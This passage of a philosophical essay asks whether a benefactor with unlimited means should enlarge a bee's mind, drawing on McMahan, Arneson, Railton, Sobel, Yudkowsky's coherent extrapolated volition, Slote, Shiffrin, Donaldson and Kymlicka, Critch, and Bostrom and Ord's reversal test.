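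The reasoning also holds only if being the same individual is enough for later welfare to count as a gain, which McMahan denies. In *The Ethics of Killing*, he describes a creature that has very pleasant experiences but no beliefs or desires, and only enough memory to see the second hand of a clock move. He concludes that there is hardly any reason, for this creature's sake, to want it to go on living. If it died and a similar creature began to have similar experiences, little would be lost. A bee is less limited, since it can remember for days which colours meant food. But its ties to its own future are probably weak, and its ties to a remade successor would be weaker still, so its stake in that successor's happiness might be close to nothing.

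The same argument applies to the unaltered bee. If weak ties reduce the bee's interest in getting a new mind, they also reduce its interest in living for 4,000 days as an ordinary bee. Extending its life might then do it little more good than letting it die and looking after another bee. To decide whether remaking is in the bee's interest, a benefactor has to compare the bee's ties to the remade animal with its ties to its own future if left unaltered.

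In the invented figures below, a bee and a person could each have a future a hundred times as good as their ordinary one, and their ties to that future would be equally weak.

| Possible future | Welfare in it | Strength of ties | Present interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bee, unaltered | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Bee, remade | 1,000 | 0.005 | 5 |
| Person, unaltered | 10,000 | 0.8 | 8,000 |
| Person, remade | 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 5,000 |

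The change is in the bee's interest but not the person's, because the bee had weaker ties to lose. The bee's interest is still tiny, and it would no longer be a reason for the change if the bee's ties to the remade animal fell below 0.001. Nobody knows how to measure these ties, so McMahan's account doesn't settle whether the change would be in a real bee's interest.

Discounting of this kind may not limit how much a benefactor with unlimited means can benefit the bee. If any ties remain, a large enough increase in later welfare will make up for their weakness, unless each increase requires a change that weakens the ties at least as much. For example, if making the future ten times as good always left the ties a tenth as strong, the bee's present interest would never grow. McMahan's view of becoming like a god suggests he expects something like this for people.

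### One large change or many small ones

A benefactor might hope to avoid these problems by changing the bee slowly. *The Ethics of Killing* discusses two cases from Derek Parfit in which a surgeon replaces someone's whole brain with exact copies of its parts. In one case, the surgeon replaces a hundredth of the brain at a time. In the other, the surgeon removes all of it before putting in any replacements. Parfit can't believe that the order of the operations could matter so much.

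McMahan thinks that whether a person survives having parts of their brain replaced could depend on the pace. If the surgeon replaced one part every six months for fifty years, each new part would work alongside much more of the older brain, and the person would survive. If the surgeon replaced fifty parts a day for two days, the person probably would not. At two parts a day for fifty days, McMahan suspects there is no right answer.

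Enlarging a bee's brain differs from replacing it with copies, but a similar rule could apply. Growing the brain from about a million neurons to a human's 86 billion in steps of 10% would take about 120 steps, and at each step the older tissue would outweigh the new by ten to one. If the bee survives each step, it survives them all, because numerical identity is transitive. On McMahan's account of survival, whether the fourth premise is true might depend on how fast the brain changes.

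Gradual change supports the fifth premise less well, because mental ties can weaken along the way. If each step preserved 95% of the direct connections and the losses compounded, only about 0.2% (0.95¹²⁰) would remain after 120 steps. But McMahan also counts overlapping chains of strong connections, which can unify a life, as they do for an old man who remembers his middle age but not his childhood. Someone who became posthuman over several centuries could have such a chain throughout. A bee's chain would be weakest at the start, when the bee had the least mental life to carry forward, and slowing the change would not make those first links much richer.

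Changing the bee slowly could also let it keep its old pleasures until it had new ones, which would reduce the losses during transition that concern Hawkins. But the bee would need a longer life first, since 120 steps in a 40-day summer would mean three a day.

Gradual change could also let the animal take part in its own development. McMahan faces the objection that his account gives people a reason to avoid improving themselves, because improvement breaks connections with who they were. He replies that people who deliberately change their characters form new connections, between the wish to be different and its fulfilment, and that these can unify a life more deeply than staying the same would. A bee can't form such a wish, so its benefactor would have to choose the first steps for it. Many steps later, the animal might understand enough for the benefactor to ask whether it wanted to change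 further.

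## Changing or idealising what a being wants

A benefactor could leave a bee's capacities as they are and change only what it wants, or leave its wants alone and give it what it would want if it knew better. Changing a being's wants makes it suspiciously easy to benefit. Giving the bee what it would want if it knew better seems more respectful, but a bee that knew much better might be too different to count as a bee.

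### A pill that replaces attachments

The forum essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Arneson. Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to particular friends and relatives, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would immediately remove all these desires. In the essay's version, if he took the pill, he would leave Sam and his career, live modestly, and spend his days happily reading about science. His life would have been very good without the pill, but with it he would be even happier and have more of his desires satisfied. He would have no illusions about his new life.

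If only the amount of satisfaction matters, Arneson should take the pill. Suppose that satisfying his present attachments for the rest of his life is worth 60 units to him, and that abandoning them counts as −60, even after he has stopped caring. If satisfying the new desires is worth 200, the pill leaves him with 200 − 60 = 140 units, a gain of 80. A larger loss would not change the argument, because we can always suppose that the new desires are stronger.

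John Rawls objected that such theories treat people as "bare persons", ready to give up any loyalty for a more satisfying life. Someone might accept that description and gladly take the pill, and the essay does not object if being satisfied is what that person cares about most. It disagrees with the summing view about an Arneson who would rather keep Sam, because that view implies he is wrong about his own good.

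Another case in the essay, from the philosopher Dale Dorsey, doesn't depend on making the new desires stronger. Faith is an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and would pass the last tests. She could instead take a pill that would make her prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey thinks she owes it to herself to become an astronaut. On a theory that counts only satisfaction, the two choices are equally good for her if the two desires are equally strong.

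Defenders of the pill can point out that people often misjudge what is good for them because they lack information, give too little weight to how they will feel later, or ignore some of their own feelings. The essay accepts this but denies that Arneson is making any such mistake. A smoker who ignores the illness he will have at sixty is ignoring something he will mind. If Arneson refuses the pill, he will never have the passion for science that it would have given him, so he is not neglecting anything he cares about or ever will.

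A utilitarian might agree that the pill would be better for Arneson but object to forcing it on him, because violating consent usually harms people and destroys trust. In the essay, these count as good practical reasons, but they don't refute the claim that he would be better off. Someone else might say that the two sets of desires are too different to compare. Arneson thinks that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. But then we would also have no reason, for the friend's sake, to prevent the accident, and most people would surely try to prevent it.

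The essay answers the complaint that all this is far-fetched by arguing that people may one day be able to reprogram conscious digital minds, and that AI systems that shift their users' preferences may already do something milder. A benefactor with unlimited means could easily make the pill.

### Counting only the wants that are already there

The essay recommends a "preference-affecting view", which favours satisfying preferences but is neutral about creating satisfied preferences. It is modelled on the view in population ethics that we have reason to make existing people happy but no reason to create happy people. On the preference-affecting view, refusing the pill is worth 60 to Arneson, taking it is worth −60, and the 200 units from his new desires do not count. A bee that already had everything it wanted would be saturated, because implanting new desires would not benefit it.

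The view has to specify which wants count. If only present wants count, the benefactor of a bee that has just eaten has no reason to save food for tomorrow, unless the bee already wants to eat tomorrow. Counting every want that will exist whatever the benefactor does is more plausible, since this includes tomorrow's hunger. But it still leaves out wants that the benefactor creates, even painful ones. Someone could give the bee a terrible thirst and never let it drink, and the thirst itself would not count against doing so. The view could avoid this by counting created wants only when they go unsatisfied, so that creating a want could harm the bee but never benefit it.

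A more permissive version would count satisfied new wants as long as they did not override present ones. Arneson's pill would still be bad for him, because it would destroy his marriage. But a benefactor could improve the bee's life by giving it a liking for music and playing it music while it went on gathering nectar. Saturation would then disappear again, since the benefactor could always add another harmless liking.

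Both versions seem to forbid some changes that people are later glad of, such as the drug that would end Sharon's depression and her career as a painter. Her later approval would exist only if she took the drug, and her new interests would override the old ones. As one way to allow such treatment, the essay suggests that a change may still be better for people if it would have been better for them by the attitudes they would have without it. Untreated, Sharon would have years of depression that she would mind terribly, and this could justify the drug, though her enjoyment of her new career could not.

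This does not help with changes whose only benefit is a new interest. Suppose parents make a reluctant child learn the cello, and at forty she loves it more than almost anything. If she had never learned, she would not have missed it. The strict version gives no weight to her love of the cello, and the permissive version counts it only if the lessons did not override her childhood wish to be outside. Much of what parents do for children is like this. Nearly all of an adult's particular interests depend on what their parents did, and giving a child new things to love seems to be one of the main ways to benefit them.

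As with the body snatchers' victims, though, being glad afterwards doesn't prove that a change was beneficial. If Arneson took a second pill that restored his old desires, he could see the first as a mistake. The essay also considers a compromise that counts new desires fully but approves of replacing old ones only if the gain passes a threshold. If the threshold were 100 units, Arneson's gain of 80 would not be enough. But if his new desires were worth 300, he would gain 180 and should take the pill. A threshold therefore gives little protection against a benefactor who can make the new satisfactions as large as necessary.

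### Wants that have shrunk to fit

People's wants can also change without a pill. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fable to explain adaptive preferences, which people form when they come to want only what they can get. If welfare is the proportion of wants satisfied, a tyrant can make people better off by keeping them poor until they stop wanting more.

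A preference-affecting view gives grounds to object to the tyrant's treatment of people who once hoped for more, because that treatment frustrated wants they already had. It gives weaker grounds in the case of their children, who may never have hoped for anything else. It would even protect the children's modest wants from a reformer who tried to get them to hope for more, just as it protects Arneson's love for Sam.

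In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They seemed to feel no anger about this until a government programme taught them about their situation. They then began to demand improvements. Their earlier lack of complaint was not good evidence that their lives were going well.

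Dismissing contentment quickly is risky, though. Elizabeth Barnes (2009), in *Disability and Adaptive Preference*, criticises people who explain away disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as mere adaptation. If we distrust someone's contentment only because we assume their life is bad, our distrust isn't evidence that it is bad.

A bee wants only the sort of thing a bee can get because natural selection fitted its wants to its abilities, not because it gave up hoping for anything else. It would keep flying to flowers even if it had other options, such as a library. This differs from adaptation in the fox, who would have enjoyed the grapes, and in the women in Andhra Pradesh, who were already suffering from hunger and dirty water.

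### An adviser who knows everything

The women's change of mind suggests that we could correct people's wants, without simply replacing them, by asking what they would want if they were better informed. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, developed this idea with the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows all the facts about himself and his situation, can imagine them vividly, and makes no mistakes in working out how to get what he wants. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

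Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want to want if he were in Lonnie's place, rather than what he would want for himself. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong essay co-written by the pseudonymous crazy88, gives an example of why this matters. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of that person already knows and has no reason to look. On Railton's account, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and circumstances, not because of the adviser's opinion. Those facts also explain why the adviser would recommend the fluids.

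Critics ask why the adviser should have any authority if a person's good depends on that person's own wants. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that information shows people what their options would be like. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want any, even though they would love it. This seems right for pineapple, which people can try without becoming very different, but it takes much more to understand what a whole life would be like.

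In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel called the fully informed approach "unworkable". As crazy88 and the co-author explain, Sobel thinks that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one may make it impossible to experience another without bias. The adviser might therefore have to live each possible life, forget it before living the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Remembering thousands of lives at once could be very different from living any of them, and might drive the adviser mad. The advice could also depend on when in the person's life the process started.

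Sobel's last objection is that an adviser who had known far better lives might conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead. Similarly, someone might think their life would not be worth living after severe brain damage, even if they would be content.

Connie Rosati questions whether the adviser can speak for the person at all. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's work, uses the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them. But if the person herself has none, she may not care what an empathetic version of herself would want, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order the pie that a chocolate-loving self would choose. Rosati also doubts that one adviser could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of determined insensitivity. Anyone adaptable enough to do so might have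 no settled personality on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that this shows only that such an adviser is difficult to imagine.

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, raises a related problem. David is miserable in a foreign city and does not know that there is a music festival near his flat. If his adviser recommends the festival because David already loves music, the advice depends on his present wants. If the adviser recommends it only because full information would turn David into a music lover, it is unclear why David, who feels nothing for music now, should care. He could at least go for an evening and find out whether he likes it. It is harder to see why he should care if he could appreciate the festival only after acquiring a different mind.

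One remedy is to idealise the adviser less. Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept an account on which a person is "fully informed" when she knows everything she is capable of knowing. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, lets the adviser base recommendations only on what it could reliably convey to the person. Both limits keep the adviser close to the person, and they would matter even more for a bee.

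### Extrapolating everyone's wants

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applied a similar idea to all of humanity, as a goal for a superintelligent AI. The AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, wherever those wants would agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* starts with the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator has only lemonade. You bring lemonade because you think your friend would ask for it if they knew. Yudkowsky's proposal also allows for how people's minds would change if they heard more arguments and knew themselves better. If nearly everyone would still want not to be turned into paperclips, the AI should prevent that, but if people would still disagree about pizza toppings, it should not interfere with their choices. Crazy88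 and the co-author stress that Yudkowsky's procedure is a way to find out what is good for people, not a definition of it, so it could be useful even if imperfect.

The standard proposal extrapolates only the wants of living humans, so the interests of animals count only as far as extrapolated humans would care about them. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret compares this to extrapolating only the wants of men, or of the chief executive whose company builds the AI, and leaving everyone else to hope that those people cared enough about them. Moret argues that leaving out animals and digital minds risks enormous suffering, and proposes extrapolating the wants of every sentient being.

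Arbital gives several reasons against this. If humans should care about animals, their own extrapolated wants will already include that concern. Extrapolated animals might also have "really damn weird preferences", such as a wish to become god-emperors ruling over other, suffering animals. Arbital mentions ichneumon wasps, many of which lay eggs in caterpillars that their larvae then eat alive. Moret replies that the victims of any such plan would also have extrapolated wants, and would strongly oppose their own suffering. That is a good reason to expect protection from the worst outcomes, but we can't infer from it what a caterpillar or a squirrel would want beyond that. Moret admits that we have no idea what a squirrel's extrapolated preferences would look like.

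Moret also tries to prevent an AI from making its task easier by creating minds that are easy to please. If the AI served whoever would exist after it acted, it could fill the world with digital minds and grant their simple wishes. Moret therefore wants it to serve the beings that exist when it acts. This is like counting only the wants a being has now, but it limits which beings count. It does not directly forbid the AI from giving an existing bee simpler wants, so the bee's protection would depend on whether its extrapolated self objected.

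The AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy has argued that extrapolation would in effect replace people with enhanced versions of themselves. Moret answers that the AI would change only models of their minds. A bee could go on gathering nectar while the AI consulted a model of a much cleverer version of it. The actual bee would stay the same, but what counts as good for it would depend on what the altered version wanted. That version might well want the AI to enlarge the real bee's mind too. Moret acknowledges that extrapolated animals might choose uplift.

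### What a bee would want if it knew more

A model of a bee would need language, imagination and a sense of its own future to understand what it would be like to have a human mind. The bee has few or none of these, so the modeller would have to decide how to add them. One modeller might make it curious and another might make it calm. Even if both models knew the same facts, the curious one might ask for a larger mind and the calm one for more flowers. Lonnie's existing tastes and character limit what his adviser can sensibly recommend, but a bee's mind would contain too little to determine which model represents it.

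*Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* says the intuition behind desire theories is that the standards for judging someone's life must not be completely alien to that person's own goals. The desires of an extrapolated bee with opinions about philosophy would probably fail this test as standards for the original bee's life. ThermoRex's request to be disconnected raises a similar difficulty, because it would come entirely from the AI the trustees had added, though they might want to treat it as the heater's own view of its good.

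Sobel worries that the adviser might prefer death to the original's simpler life. One commenter on crazy88's co-written essay replies that the adviser would recommend uplift instead, since anyone able to create the adviser could presumably raise the original to the same level. This would bring back the remaking argument as advice from the bee itself. In another comment, Yudkowsky suggests that the adviser's preference for death might come from people's tendency to feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. A consistent adviser would judge how each experience would be for the original, rather than treat the simpler life as a loss compared with its own.

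Yudkowsky also says that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea, but that he doesn't want the strength of that craving to count as a reason to give him the drug. A bee's adviser could likewise love Haydn without that being a reason to give the bee a mind that could appreciate his music. The adviser would have to judge the change by what the bee values now, and the bee presumably has no values that concern Haydn.

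A more modest approach would correct only the bee's factual errors. Yudkowsky describes separating what someone ultimately values from what they believe, and then replacing the false beliefs with true ones. Without enlarging the bee's mind, the benefactor can guide it to a full flower when it is flying towards one that another bee has just emptied, or remove a crab spider hiding on the petals.

Even this approach requires identifying what the insect wants. The male jewel beetle on its beer bottle may have mistaken the bottle for a female. Or it may want something large, brown, shiny and dimpled, in which case it has made no mistake. It may not have a separate belief that the benefactor could correct without changing the want. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls some simple mental states "pushmi-pullyu representations" because a single state both represents how things are and directs the animal's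 response.

Learning can provide some evidence. According to Zhuang, Railton thinks experience can gradually move people's wants towards what is good for them. Lonnie might happen to drink clear fluids, feel better, and come to prefer them when he is ill. Bees similarly learn to pass over colours that have not led to sugar, which suggests they wanted the sugar and not the colour. The beetle stays on the bottle, so its behaviour provides no such evidence. To call the bottle a mistake, the benefactor has to appeal to what the response evolved to do.

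Correcting only factual errors therefore avoids remaking most bees, but it gives a benefactor no reason to go beyond saturation. The larger problem returns if "what it is like to have a human mind" counts as a fact the bee is missing. Norlin's limit would exclude that fact, since a bee can't know it. Shemmer's limit would exclude nearly everything, unless letting a bee taste something counts as conveying information to it.

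Letting a bee try its options may be the closest equivalent to giving it good advice. A benefactor could let it try different nectars, nest temperatures and objects to roll, and then see what it chose once it was familiar with them all. The bee could not try a larger mind in the same way. If the benefactor gave it one for a day and then restored its old brain, the bee would not remember enough of that day to show whether it wanted another day like it.

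## Reasons to stop short of the maximum

A bee can't try out a larger mind and report whether it is better off, so its benefactor has to decide how much to enlarge its mind. The remaking argument's first premise is that benefiting a being as much as possible means giving it the highest welfare anyone could give it. This is nearly true by definition, but a good benefactor might still aim for less than the maximum.

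Nature-fulfilment theorists would stop at a healthy bee in a good meadow because they think nothing more would be good for it. Other people can accept that more would benefit the bee and still stop there, because they deny that the benefactor has a duty, or even a right, to provide more. The two positions are easy to confuse. An owner who says a dog has had enough treats might mean that another would do the dog no good, or only that nobody owes it one.

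### Having enough

Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, argues that it can be perfectly rational to knowingly choose less than one could have. He borrows the word "satisficing" from economics, where it describes people and firms that stop looking once they find a satisfactory result. Someone selling a house, for instance, may ask a price he considers good without trying to get the highest one. The economist Herbert Simon still expected a firm that knew of several satisfactory options to choose the best of them.

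Slote thinks that people can also turn down something better when it is right in front of them. Suppose it is mid-afternoon, you have had a good lunch, and there are free snacks in a refrigerator beside your desk. You would enjoy one, and you are not dieting, busy or worried about spoiling your dinner, but you leave them alone because you are fine as you are. A snack may seem too small to count as a good, so Slote also discusses fairy tales in which someone with a single wish asks for enough money to keep their family comfortable for life, even though they know they could ask for much more and would be better off with it.

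The last point is essential to Slote's view. He compares moderation with self-sacrifice. Someone may want to die to save others even though it is not the best thing for them, so what people want can differ from what is good for them. Similarly, the extra money would be good for the moderate wisher, who doesn't care to have it. Slote limits what people need to pursue without changing their welfare ceilings.

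The philosopher Philip Pettit objects that the wisher has a reason to choose moderate wealth, since it is good enough, but no reason to choose it over great wealth. Slote replies that a choice can be rational without such a reason. For example, the British politician Arthur Balfour supposedly spent twenty minutes trying to decide which of two equally good staircases to climb to a party, when he could rationally have taken either. But Pettit's objection concerns options that are not equally good. Slote's better reply is that a moderate person can have a reason to refuse great wealth, namely that it is much more than she needs.

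Only the person whose life it is should turn down a benefit on the grounds that their life is already good enough. If a contented adult turns down a larger mind because they are happy as they are, a benefactor should leave them alone. But if an owner could give a healthy old dog twelve more good years by adding a harmless drop to its water, and declined because the dog had already had a decent life, most people would think the owner was being mean.

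Slote extends satisficing to helping others in a view he calls satisficing consequentialism. On this view, an act can be right if its results are good enough compared with those of the alternatives, even if another act would have done more good. How much this requires depends on what "enough" means. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014), distinguishes an absolute threshold from a share of the best possible improvement, and finds both in Slote's work.

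When the benefactor has unlimited means, only an absolute threshold allows it to stop at an ordinary bee's life. Suppose a bee's life is worth 35 units and the benefactor could remake the bee so that its life was worth 4,000. If 30 units are enough, the benefactor doesn't have to do anything. But if it has to provide half of the best possible improvement, it must add about 1,980 units, far more than an ordinary bee's life could contain. And if there is no limit to how far the bee could improve, half of the best possible improvement has no meaning.

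Even an absolute threshold gives the benefactor no reason to refuse an improvement that requires no sacrifice. In another of Slote's examples, someone selling a house has a firm offer of a good price and could safely wait a few days for a better one, but accepts at once. Slote thinks this is reasonable because holding out for more can seem grasping. But if the seller had firm offers of both $80,000 and $90,000, he sees no objection to taking the higher one. A harmless improvement to a bee's life is more like the firm offer of $90,000.

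### Gold from the sky

In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), Seana Shiffrin gives benefactors a firmer reason to hold back. She imagines a rich man who wants to share his wealth with the already comfortable people of a neighbouring island. He can't visit or speak to them, so he flies over and drops cubes of gold, each worth millions of dollars, taking care not to hit anyone. Most islanders are delighted, but one cube breaks a man's arm. The man keeps the gold and may be better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks the donor has still wronged him.

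The gold is what Shiffrin calls a pure benefit, one that makes a life better without removing or preventing any harm. A rescuer may break an unconscious person's arm if that is the only way to save them from a greater harm, such as drowning. Shiffrin thinks nobody may break an unconscious patient's arm to give the patient a supernormal memory or a much higher IQ. Suppose the broken arm lowers the patient's welfare by 10 units, and the rescue and the memory are each worth 100. The patient ends up 90 units ahead either way, but only the rescue seems permissible without the patient's consent.

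If this is right, relief from harm has a natural end. Once a bee is free of hunger, parasites and crab spiders, there is little left to relieve, unless its death at the end of the summer is also a harm. Relieving that harm would mean giving the bee a longer life. Pure benefits could go on forever, but a benefactor needs consent to give those that come with serious harm or risk, and a bee can't consent. Like Slote, Shiffrin limits what someone may or must do without denying that more would be good for the recipient.

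The advice is fairly clear for real animals. A vet may cut a dog open to remove a tumour, but not to give it the power of speech. If the being is an adult human, the benefactor can ask permission. But the line between relieving harm and providing a pure benefit depends on what counts as a harm. If apes are like disabled humans, as Dvorsky suggests, uplift would be a kind of medical treatment.

Shiffrin's principle may also rule out too much. Nobody agrees to their own birth, and every life contains some serious harm. Shiffrin accepts that having children is therefore morally riskier than people think, though she does not conclude that it is always wrong. Many people will doubt the principle instead. Parents also put children through a good deal of distress for the sake of music or sport, even though going without these would not harm them.

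A benefactor with unlimited means could avoid violating the principle. If every cube had landed softly on the sand, no one's arm would have been broken. Similarly, the benefactor could remake the bee without pain or any risk of failure. Shiffrin's distinction would then rule out the change only if losing its old life harmed the bee, which raises the questions about identity again.

### Leaving animals to run their own lives

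Some people object to outside control even when it does no harm. In *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013) argue that what people owe an animal depends partly on the community it belongs to. In their theory, domesticated animals such as dogs are fellow citizens of a mixed society, while wild animals have sovereignty over their own territory, much as foreign nations do. Animals that live among people without taking part in their society are in between, like resident foreigners. The theory forbids people to harm or kill any of these animals for human benefit.

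Donaldson and Kymlicka think that a dog should have public health insurance, because it already lives by rules that keep it and others safe. They do not extend this to wild animals, because people would have to trap them, cage them, and control their food and movements. People may still help wild animals after a natural disaster or during a plague if this does not undermine the animals' communities.

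Sovereignty mainly protects wild animals against human expansion, which Donaldson and Kymlicka compare to the European colonisation of the Americas. It would forbid new roads and mines in wild habitat. It also gives a benefactor a reason not to redesign wild foxes, since foxes whose minds someone else had planned would have little control over their own affairs. Sovereignty does not protect dogs in this way. As citizens, dogs are entitled to more help, though Donaldson and Kymlicka want that help to suit the capacities an animal already has.

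Their argument about health care is less persuasive when the benefactor has unlimited means. Someone who could cure every infected fox from a distance would not need traps or cages, and the cured foxes would be as free as before. To justify holding back, the benefactor would then have to believe that it matters to foxes to run their own lives, even when interference makes them healthier and no less free.

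Horta (2013) makes a more basic objection in *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature*. Donaldson and Kymlicka allow some help but limit it to protect wild communities, and Horta thinks this limit relies on the false belief that animals generally live well in nature. Most animals belong to species that have huge numbers of young, most of which soon die in pain. If a frog lays 2,000 eggs in her life and the population stays the same size, only about two of her offspring live to breed. The objection is weaker if such young animals can't feel anything, and tadpoles are more likely to feel than insect larvae.

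If Horta is right, sovereignty is a poor reason to withhold relief from suffering, but it could still be a reason to withhold pure benefits. Curing a fox's mange and giving it an interest in philosophy both interfere with the fox, but only the cure relieves present suffering.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch offers a more general basis for non-interference. In *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), he defines a boundary as a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings, physically or cognitively, and whose location isn't just a matter of the system's opinion. Examples include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders. People often have rules for crossing boundaries, such as asking before hugging the boss.

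Critch wants to use boundaries to fill a gap in bargaining theory. Economists usually predict a deal by comparing it with what each side would get if the talks failed. But that outcome can depend on what happens during the talks, since someone who makes a violent threat may end up in jail. Utility functions don't provide a fixed starting point either, because adding 100 to every value doesn't change what the person prefers. Critch suggests that boundaries can provide one, because people who can go home and live as they please have a secure alternative to any deal. Later in the series, Critch treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, partly because outsiders can observe them more easily.

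Boundaries are useful when deciding how to help a bee, because nobody can discover the bee's preferences about larger minds. A benefactor can plant flowers nearby without crossing the bee's boundary, but growing new tissue in its brain would cross it. Critch's reason for respecting boundaries depends on bargaining, though, and the bee isn't bargaining with anyone, so the reason applies to it only by analogy.

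A strict rule against crossing boundaries would also produce bad results. Some flies lay their eggs inside bumblebees, and the larvae eat their hosts from within. The benefactor would have to cross the bee's boundary to remove a larva, as a vet does when operating on a dog, so the bee would die under a strict rule. A more sensible rule would allow crossings that restore what the boundary normally protects. Other crossings would require permission, which contented adults can give but bees cannot.

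Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Critch's essay, treats violated boundaries and bad outcomes as separate problems. In principle, someone could ignore all of humanity's boundaries and still give it the best possible world. Respect for boundaries, like sovereignty, therefore limits what a benefactor may do but does not change the bee's highest possible welfare.

### Being glad afterwards

When nobody can consent in advance, approval might come later. In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin says that parents' authority over children depends on "future-oriented consent", meaning what the child will come to welcome. A benefactor could similarly make only those changes that the being would later approve of. Like requiring consent, this rule limits what the benefactor may do.

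The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin treated a person's approval as a condition on what is good for them. In his view, other people's love does little to improve the life of a misanthrope who thinks it worthless. If this condition applied to every being, nectar could not be good for a bee unless the bee could approve of it, so the condition makes sense only for beings that can reflect on their lives.

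A benefactor who designs a mind can also make it grateful. Someone who turned a bee into a philosopher, or into a creature that did nothing but count tiles, could make it delighted with the change, so the rule would allow anything. Ronald Dworkin saw a version of this problem and held that approval does not count if the means of securing it weakened the person's ability to judge the change. This excludes brainwashing a contented adult, but it does not rule out changing the bee, which had no such ability to weaken. Two very different minds could also each be glad of the change, as with the curious and calm models of a cleverer bee.

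Regret might be more informative, as long as the benefactor has done nothing to prevent it. If a remade animal thinks carefully about its old life and wishes it had stayed as it was, that is some evidence that the change was a mistake. A dog can't express such regret, but the benefactor could make a small, reversible change, such as sharpening its sense of smell, and see whether the dog sought out more smells or avoided them. An adult human can judge the change before and after it happens. If they refuse it now, a prediction that they would be grateful later is a weak reason to override them.

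### Would lowering the capacity be better?

A person who says that a dog's mind is fine as it is may simply be used to dogs as they are. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an unjustified preference for the present state. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. About 60% of the customers with reliable service preferred to keep it, and only 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers with the less reliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and only 5.8% preferred the more reliable service.

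In the reversal test, people who think raising some capacity would be bad consider whether lowering it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they must believe the present level is better than any level near it. Few points on a scale can be like this, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level were one of them. People who think cleverer dogs would be worse off therefore need to explain why duller dogs would not be better off.

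There is sometimes a good reason not to increase a trait. Defenders of disenhancement think that a hen in a crowded shed would be better off with less sight. Bostrom and Ord agree that making everyone four inches taller might do no good, because people would need new clothes, buildings and vehicles and would get no obvious benefit.

They find the usual arguments for keeping human intelligence at its present level less convincing. Evolution may have found the best ratio of heart size to body size, but it selects for reproduction rather than happiness, and some of the old disadvantages of a large brain have shrunk. Food is easier to get, and surgeons can deliver babies whose heads are too large for the birth canal. This reply is even stronger for a bee whose benefactor can provide all the nectar a larger brain would need.

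A being would have to adjust to greater intelligence only once, while the gains could last. The risks might be serious, but a change can also turn out much better than anyone expected. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen poetry or humour. This is a good reason not to conclude that a simple being would gain little just because it cannot imagine the gains. But those gains went to later generations, as they would in uplift through breeding.

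Bostrom and Ord proposed a second test that addresses drawbacks and risks together. Suppose a poison in the water supply will slightly damage everyone's brain, and people take a permanent gene therapy that raises their intelligence just enough to make up for it. Years later the poison begins to clear, so everyone will become cleverer than people were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would probably have been good even if there had never been any poison, since it would have led to the same level of intelligence.

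Someone could refuse to add the poison simply because poisoning people is wrong, whatever level of intelligence is best. Bostrom and Ord allow for this, since they ask only about consequences and leave open whether there are moral limits on how people may bring them about. The test therefore affects the proposed limits differently, as the case of a wild fox illustrates.

| Reason to stop | What it limits | Making the fox cleverer | Making the fox duller |
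|---|---|---|---|
| It already lives well as a fox | What is good for the fox | No gain | A loss if it then lives less well as a fox |
| It has enough | What the benefactor has to do | Optional | Wrong if the fox no longer has enough |
| It can't consent to harmful pure benefits | What the benefactor may do | Wrong if it brings serious harm or risk | Wrong unless it spares the fox something worse |
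| It has sovereignty or a boundary | What the benefactor may do | Wrong as interference | Wrong as interference |
| It would not approve later | What the benefactor may do | Wrong | Wrong |

Only the reason in the first row implies that the fox's present mind is about as good for it as any other. A nature-fulfilment theorist can explain why, but the explanation, like Hauskeller's view of dogs, is more convincing against giving the fox the ability to do algebra than against slightly improving its memory. Someone who gives any of the other reasons can oppose changes in both directions without thinking that the fox's present mind is ideal. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlook another way to justify preferring the present level, and that their test is useful in fewer situations than they believe.

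The idea of having enough is still open to doubt, because a benefactor may call a bee's life good enough only because bees normally live that way. If bees had always lived twice as long, the benefactor might have thought their current lifespan too short. A threshold based on freedom from hunger, disease and fear would be less arbitrary, but many wild bees would fall below it, so benefactors would have to give a good deal of help before they could stop.

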